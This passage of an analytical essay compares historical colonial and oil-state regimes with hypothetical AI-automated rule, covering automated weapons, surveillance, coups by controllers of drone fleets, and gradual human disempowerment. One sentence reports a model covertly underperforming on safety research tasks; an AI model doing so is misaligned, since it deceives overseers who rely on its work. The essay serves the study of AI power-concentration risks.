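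Two other savings, on food and on land, fit the later years better. Native people had lost their hunting grounds, and the government was feeding many of them under the treaties. A supporter of compulsory schooling in the early 1890s argued that "to fight them is cruel; to feed them is wasteful". Thomas J. Morgan, who became commissioner of Indian affairs in 1889, expected educated Indians to live off small farms and release the rest of the reservations, which covered nearly 190,000 square miles, for other settlers. Under a law of 1887, the government was already dividing reservations into private plots and selling off what it called the surplus. Native landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934.

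But Congress could take land without changing anybody's mind, and it often did. Reformers had moral reasons as well. Many were Protestants who thought killing or starving Native people was a sin and believed Native people could become citizens. They had influence with voters and congressmen in the East, where few people wanted reservation land. So the government depended on the opinion of people who would not accept extermination and did not want to pay for rations indefinitely. This is close to Galtung's chain, except that the reformers decided what the Native people at the far end of it needed.

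Officials soon doubted that the schools worked. Around 1901 the Commissioner of Indian Affairs complained that the government had spent $45 million in twenty years to educate at most 20,000 pupils, or at least $2,250 each. He expected another twenty years to cost over $70 million and thought money spent near the children's homes would do more good. The schools were meant to end Native peoples' separate existence, but they also brought together children from peoples who had rarely met and gave them English as a common language. Some former pupils used it to organise across tribal lines, and several helped to found the Society of American Indians in 1911.

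The schools are therefore a counterexample to the idea that rulers ignore the beliefs of people whose labour they don't need. A government may want to change such people because it finds them expensive or because its own supporters insist on it. It may also want something other than legitimacy. Pratt taught patriotism, but he mainly wanted Lakota children to stop living as Lakota, so that there would eventually be no separate people left to rule, feed or make treaties with.

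### Peoples left alone

Historians know about Banda and the Herero because so many people died. Even if conquerors had little use for any of the peoples they destroyed, studying only those peoples can't show how dangerous it is to be dispensable. Suppose ten dispensable peoples were destroyed. Destruction was the normal outcome if there were twelve dispensable peoples in all, but rare if there were two hundred. Nobody knows the total, because conquerors leave few records about people they left alone.

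The Ovambo, in the north of South West Africa, were one such people. They outnumbered the Herero and had guns, and Germany never really governed them. They also show how hard it is to find a pure case, because employers came to rely on Ovambo men who travelled south for work, especially after the discovery of diamonds in 1908.

Even within American history, the treatment of conquered Native peoples varied widely. The army marched some 16,000 Cherokee out of the South-East in 1838, and perhaps a quarter of them died. In gold-rush California, settlers and state-funded militias killed thousands of Native people, while other settlers forced Native people to work on their ranches. Later governments confined survivors to reservations and sent their children to boarding schools such as Carlisle. White Americans could have done without the labour of almost all these people, so this can't explain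 why some died, some were moved and others were sent to school. The value of the land, the cost of fighting and the views of distant voters differed much more from case to case.

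## Which features of these regimes AI-automated rule would lack

Every ruler described so far needed people to carry out his violence, and most also needed people to work for him. Under AI-automated rule, machines would do nearly all of the violence and labor. The table compares this hypothetical regime with the historical ones.

| Regime | Labour the rulers needed | How easily they could replace people | Who enforced | Beliefs they managed |
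|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica before 1807 | Gang work on sugar estates | Easily, from slave ships | Overseers, drivers, militia, Maroons, British troops | Deterrence and coordination beliefs of the enslaved; loyalty of poor whites |
| US South, 1830–65 | Field and domestic work | Only through births, for the region as a whole | Owners, overseers, patrols | Mostly deterrence beliefs, with some preaching of legitimacy; opinions of white Southerners |
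| Congo Free State | Rubber, food and porters | With difficulty | African sentries and soldiers under a few Europeans | Villagers' deterrence beliefs; opinion in Europe |
| Katanga after 1925 | Settled, increasingly skilled miners | At a high cost | Recruiters, police, company managers | Work habits and religion, through schools and missions |
| British India | Soldiers, clerks and taxpayers | Soldiers with difficulty | Indian soldiers and police, British troops | Soldiers' trust; legitimacy beliefs of landlords and graduates |
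| Banda, 1621 | Nutmeg growers | Easily, from slave traders | Company soldiers | Deterrence beliefs of the replacements |
| South West Africa, 1904–08 | Herders and labourers for the settlers, though not for the army | With difficulty | German soldiers | Herero deterrence beliefs; soldiers' view of themselves; opinion in Germany |
| American West after 1871 | Almost none | No need | Army, officials, teachers | Children's language, religion and loyalties; opinion in the East |
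| AI-automated rule | Almost none | Machines already do the work | Machines, and whoever controls them | Unknown |

Banda and the American West show what can happen to people whose work a ruler doesn't need. No case shows what happens when a ruler doesn't need soldiers, so evidence on that has to come from today's partly automated armies and police forces.

### Daily work and non-interference

A rubber gatherer in Abir's territory owed four kilos every fortnight, so he could fail 26 times a year. In a district with 1,000 gatherers, that would make 26,000 deliveries a year. If one in twenty fell short, the sentries would have 1,300 failures to punish, or between three and four a day. If the company had wanted the villagers only to stay away from its posts, and one man in a hundred had broken that rule each year, the sentries would have had ten people to punish a year.

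Terror was so frequent on plantations and in the rubber districts in large part because rulers needed people to work every day, not just to refrain from resisting. A ruler who needs no human labour has no quotas to enforce and no runaways to recover. He also has less need to persuade people, since much of the preaching in Georgia and the schooling in Katanga aimed to produce willing workers.

But the need for labour also kept people alive. Let h be what a group's presence costs the ruler, including the land it occupies, the food he has to give it and the damage it might do. As before, c is the cost of killing or expelling the group, v is the value of its work and r is the cost of replacing it. Getting rid of the group pays only if

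h > c + the smaller of v and r.

Suppose h is 30, c is 20, and v and r are both 50. If the ruler got rid of the people, he would lose 70 to gain 30, so he keeps them and makes them work. If machines take over the work, v falls to zero, and he would lose only 20 to gain 30.

Automation could also lower the other two numbers. Automated weapons might cut c from 20 to 5, because the ruler would have no soldiers to pay or persuade. Surveillance and cheap food might cut h from 30 to 3, because watched people could do little damage and feeding them would take a tiny share of his wealth. If both happened, he would again have no reason to remove anyone.

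Dispensable people face less terror as long as they have nothing the ruler wants and cannot do him much harm. The Ovambo were in roughly that position, and Germany mostly left them alone. The Bandanese were not, because they lived among the nutmeg trees and could sell to other traders. Violence against dispensable people also follows a different pattern. The Dutch destroyed Bandanese society in a single campaign, whereas Jamaican overseers, who needed enslaved people's labour, whipped them for generations.

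It therefore matters how much land and energy a ruler with AI would want. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes an economy in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities, even if nobody wants to hurt them.

A ruler who did not need people's labour might still need to stop them from interfering. Congolese villagers hurt the rubber companies by cutting vines, and people could cut an automated economy's power lines and cables. A ruler who could not guard or bury these would still have to frighten the people living near them. He might also try to change what people think. The American government spent heavily on boarding schools to change children whose labour it did not need.

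### Soldiers who cannot refuse

The earlier arithmetic of rebellion can show why Arendt made an exception for robot soldiers. In Apolte's model, a rising has a better chance when more people join it, partly because those people stop serving the regime. Let s be the share of the group that a subject expects to join, and let k be the share of the regime's strength that depends on people who might join. The chance that the rising fails is then

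q = 0.95 × (1 − ks).

The table shows what happens as the ruler replaces people with machines. The row where k is 1 is the case already described. The gain from a successful uprising is again 10.

| Share of the regime's strength that depends on people who might join | Share who must be expected to join if the punishment is 10 | The same if the punishment is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 47% | 79% |
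| Three-quarters | 63% | No share is enough |
| Half | 95% | No share is enough |
| A quarter | No share is enough | No share is enough |

A ruler who needed people for only a quarter of his strength could keep order with the milder punishment even if every subject expected all the others to rebel, so coordination beliefs would no longer matter to him. He would still need deterrence beliefs, because k and q in this sum are the subjects' estimates. If his machines were invincible but his subjects thought he was bluffing, he would have to fight.

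*Gradual Disempowerment* describes two ways human enforcers restrain a government. They can refuse particular orders, and they may overthrow the government, or stand aside while others do, if it does too much harm to the population it recruits them from. In the colonial cases, these restraints protected the enforcers' own communities much more than anyone else's. The rubber companies hired sentries from far away, and Trotha's soldiers kept pursuing the Herero after one of their officers had objected. The sepoys' families in Awadh had more protection, because the British had to consider what the soldiers would hear from home. Automating enforcement would therefore remove much of the protection that citizens have when their sons and daughters serve in the army, but would make little difference to a conquered people whom outsiders already police.

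Arms races give governments a reason to automate that is unrelated to controlling their own subjects. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that military leaders in an arms race will conclude that AI should replace human operators because it is faster and may be cheaper. The paper suggests that each country might do best to insist that its enemies keep humans in control of their weapons, since human soldiers have some compassion and machines may not. It also discusses whether AI weapons could allow for human disobedience. Engineers could in principle build machines that refuse unlawful orders, but the ruler buying them might prefer machines that obey every order.

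The opinion of a few people would still matter greatly to a ruler with a fully automated army. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that automated forces could make coups more likely, and that a group outside the state might build such a force from scratch. In 1857 a fifth of the Indian troops had to mutiny to match the British in numbers, but an engineer with secret control over a drone fleet would not have to win over anyone. Hume's despot had to lead several thousand guards by their opinion, whereas a ruler with an automated army might have to worry about a few dozen people, each far more dangerous than a guard.

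### Policing and war in 2026

Armies have already automated some killing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, cites a report to the UN Security Council that autonomous drones tracked and attacked retreating forces in Libya, one of the first documented cases of weapons choosing targets without direct human control. The Lancet, a Russian attack drone, carries an Nvidia computing module to track targets. Military planners want more autonomy partly because an enemy can jam the radio link to a remotely operated weapon.

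Police have automated surveillance much more than the use of force. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems that governments use for surveillance or to pick out suspects, drawing mostly on public sources gathered in the summer of 2025. One company's licence-plate cameras cover more than 6,000 American cities, and 13 British police forces use vans with live facial recognition. In Xinjiang, in western China, a police platform combines medical, biometric, location and communications data on the Uyghur minority.

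The Xinjiang platform is only partly automated. Officials type in reports on their neighbours, such as who has donated to a mosque. Sania and colleagues cite investigations that found that simple rules, rather than machine learning, determined who was detained. Police officers then make the arrests, and guards run the camps. None of the six systems can arrest anyone, so a government using them still depends on people willing to make arrests.

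But human involvement doesn't guarantee much human judgement. Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza, recommended people as targets, and about 10 percent of its identifications were wrong. The military said that analysts checked each target against international law. According to investigative reports, the analysts spent about 20 seconds on each one, only long enough to confirm that the target was a man. These analysts could have refused, as any soldier can. But when a system produces names faster than people can examine them, analysts are less likely to refuse, because they don't look closely enough to find a specific reason to object.

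### What surveillance does to beliefs

Colonial officials often did not know who had disobeyed them, so they compensated by taking hostages, putting heads on poles and, in the Congo, collecting baskets of hands. In the earlier calculation, a ruler who caught one offender in ten needed a punishment of 400. If cameras and phone records let him catch eight in ten, he would need a punishment of only 50. A ruler who can catch most offenders can therefore give up the most gruesome displays, as long as people know how likely they are to be caught.

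Surveillance also lets a ruler act before a crowd gathers. Moscow's metro introduced Sfera, a system that lets passengers pay with their faces. By 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests, according to Sania and colleagues, and past protesters reported that police arrested them before big holidays. Simon Kimbangu's visitors in 1921 could see how many others had come, but if police arrest the likely organisers beforehand, nobody learns how large the crowd would have been.

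A ruler who reads private messages might learn how many people hate him, while those people don't know how many others do. Neither the CIA nor Khomeini knew how many Iranians hated the shah in 1977. But if people know that the ruler reads their messages, they are easier to deter and also more careful about what they write, so he gets the same polite agreement that misled slaveholders and British officials.

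Mistakes can weaken deterrence too, because people have less reason to obey if obedience doesn't keep them safe. The damage depends partly on how many people are flagged. Suppose a system flags 10,000 people in a region of a million, and a tenth of them are innocent. An innocent person's risk of being flagged is then about one in a thousand, which is unlikely to drive many to revolt. If the system flags 300,000 people and a tenth are again innocent, the risk is about one in 24. The damage also depends on why people are flagged. Lavender was more likely to mark someone as a militant if they changed phones and addresses every few months, which is common in a war. People who have to move can't make themselves safe by obeying.

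### The intelligence curse and its critics

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make the economic case that AI will free rulers from needing popular support in The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 essay series. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes and profits, and can threaten a government's hold on power, by voting or by revolt. If AI does the work, schools and hospitals no longer pay for themselves. The state would gain little by employing human teachers, though parents may still want them.

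Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. They expect taxes on AI companies to grow towards such shares of revenue. In The Intelligence Curse they also use an example from ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite with bronze weapons could dominate everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm whole populations, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Drones that a few people own and nobody else can match would again let a small elite dominate.

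*Gradual Disempowerment* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a greedy ruler. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors argue that states came to serve their citizens largely because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and needed most of them to obey the law voluntarily. Even when South Korea and Taiwan were autocracies, they educated their people for economic reasons, and that education later helped make them democracies. As AI takes over these roles, competition pushes every government and company to automate further. Redistribution doesn't solve the problem, because people who live on payments from the state no longer have leverage over it and have a new reason to fear it.

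The two works give good reason to expect neglect but less reason to expect terror, which rulers in the historical cases used most persistently where they wanted labour.

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, thinks autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure. The technology moves easily across borders, so even a powerful security agency can't block every cyberattack. A ruler can't threaten software as officers in the Congo threatened their soldiers, because he can't imprison it and it may copy itself elsewhere. He also can't inspire loyalty or honour in software, which can only simulate them. Veitch also expects AI to leave more citizens redundant and resentful, in states whose claim to rule often rests on economic growth.

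The argument about punishment is weaker than it looks, since rulers have always relied on rifles, which have no loyalty either. A ruler needs machines to be reliable, but the most capable AI systems are less reliable than rifles. OpenAI reported in November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that one of its models had done worse on some work without disclosing it. A ruler's machines might also fail together, because thousands of copies of one AI model would share the same flaws, much as the suspect cartridge in 1857 presented every Bengal regiment with the same choice. He could copy the British remedy and buy from rival developers, but he would then depend on more of them.

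Whether citizens who lose their jobs to automation are dangerous to a ruler depends on which jobs are automated first. Their anger may not matter much if the police are already machines. But if clerks and programmers lose their jobs while the police are still human, the ruler has more angry people to control and must rely on officers who may be their relatives. Drago and Laine think AI may replace work done on computers some time before robots replace manual labour, and Veitch's warning about resentful citizens would apply most during that interval.

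### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

*The Intelligence Curse* and *Gradual Disempowerment* compare AI with oil. A government with oil can fund itself without taxing its citizens, and oil wells need few workers, many of them foreigners. In one way, oil states are a better comparison than slave colonies, because they show what happens when a government doesn't need its people's labour. But they still have human soldiers and officials, so they can't show what automated enforcement would do.

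Drago and Laine take their main example from Eibl and Hertog's *From Rents to Welfare* (2023), which examines why some oil-rich rulers are generous. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource revenue per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000. Each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. Child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

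Oil alone did not make Oman's government generous. In 1968, after the discovery of oil, Sultan Said spent 75 percent of his budget on defence, 1.3 percent on health and 0.8 percent on education. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." A revolt began in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965, and by 1968 its leaders wanted to overthrow the whole regime. When another group threatened the rest of the country, Said's son Qaboos deposed him in July 1970 with British support.

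Qaboos ordered schools, clinics and water supplies within days. Oman had 3 schools in 1970 and 68 three years later. He kept spending heavily on the army too, and it had defeated the rebels by 1976. Eibl and Hertog also compared countries around the world. In oil-rich countries where a mass movement had threatened to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment over the next 15 years was 15 percentage points higher than in oil states without such a threat. They found no similar effect from separatist movements, probably because schools and clinics don't satisfy people who want their own state.

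So fear sometimes leads rulers to provide for people whose work they don't need. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI to keep governments dependent on their citizens, overlooks this when it lists Oman among the oil states where most citizens "live in abject poverty". Oman's child mortality in 2010 was less than a third of the Middle Eastern average.

A ruler can also respond to the threat of revolt by making it harder to organise. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, model this choice. People rebel if

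chance of success × gain from success > cost of rebelling.

Suppose each rebel loses 20 by joining a revolt that has a 40 percent chance of success, and would gain 60 if it succeeded. The expected gain is 24, which is more than the loss, so people rebel. The ruler can prevent this by closing newspapers and banning meetings. That makes people worse off and raises the gain from success to 70, but if it cuts the chance of success to 20 percent, the expected gain falls to 14. He can also prevent the revolt by improving people's lives and allowing them more freedom. The chance of success might rise to 50 percent, but if people now have only 30 to gain, the expected gain is 15.

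Repression damages the economy, which matters much more to a ruler who depends on taxes than to one who depends on oil. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that threatened governments with oil or foreign aid tended to restrict freedoms and become more authoritarian, while those without such income tended to become more democratic. *A political economy of human rights*, a comparison of many countries, also found more torture, killing and imprisonment where governments relied on oil.

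These results fit Oman better than they first seem to. Qaboos made people better off by giving them schools and clinics, but he didn't give them a parliament or a free press. Oil money lets a ruler do both at once, though he may have to share a lot of it. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, calculate that handing out a large share of oil money can prevent conflict but a small share can cause it.

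Drago and Laine accept that the threat of revolt helped people in Oman, but they doubt it would work against a government with advanced AI. They point out that such a ruler would still have an incentive to neglect people and could return to repression once the danger had passed. Eibl and Hertog partly answer this by arguing that welfare programmes tend to last because cutting them would give the opposition something to rally around. But this protects people only if the ruler fears the opposition. Drago and Laine's remaining objection, that AI surveillance and drones would let him detect and defeat any revolt, is therefore decisive. This objection doesn't depend on oil, and oil states offer no evidence for it, since all of them still rely on human soldiers.

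### Citizens with votes, courts and relatives in office

The Herero and the Bandanese never had a vote in the states that destroyed them, but an AI-automated regime would probably begin in a country whose people have long had courts, newspapers and relatives in the civil service. The Intelligence Curse cites a finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, though those already fairly democratic did not. Norway, the best-known exception, has a national oil fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

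*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, expects these protections to last and says that humans "will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI", but whether they will is in dispute. Indians could vote in the 1930s but could not remove the viceroy, and *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a future in which elections continue while politicians depend on AI to draft and explain the laws. Courts have a similar weakness, because a judgment against a ruler has an effect only if someone enforces it. Today police officers and other officials do this, and they could take the court's side.

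The recent record of democratic control is mixed. Amsterdam built a system to detect welfare fraud, found that it wrongly flagged immigrants more often, and shut it down after a series of audits. American attempts to regulate the licence-plate cameras have had less success. Sania and colleagues say this is partly because thousands of businesses, homeowners' associations and police departments own and run the cameras, and no one is clearly responsible for the whole network.

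Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts like *Gradual Disempowerment* show societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He says these accounts include the processes that make disempowerment worse but leave out those that would slow it, such as protest movements and political conflict. He compares this to a bank run, in which people change what happens by acting on what they expect. If enough citizens expect AI to make them powerless, they may fight over it long before it does. Jedlička calls such a rupture a "social singularity".

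Citizens would have an advantage that most conquered peoples lacked, because they can see the change coming while the economy and the army still need them. The Bandanese faced an invasion within a few years of refusing the Dutch monopoly, and by then their only leverage was a crop that other people could grow. Office workers in 2026 can still strike, and soldiers can still refuse to fire on them. Kulveit and his co-authors reply that noticing the danger may not be enough, because any country or company that holds back could lose to one that doesn't. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect resistance, but not to expect it to succeed. Resistance would have the best chance before the police and the army are automated. After that, a general strike would do the ruler little harm, and the strikers would have no soldiers to win over.
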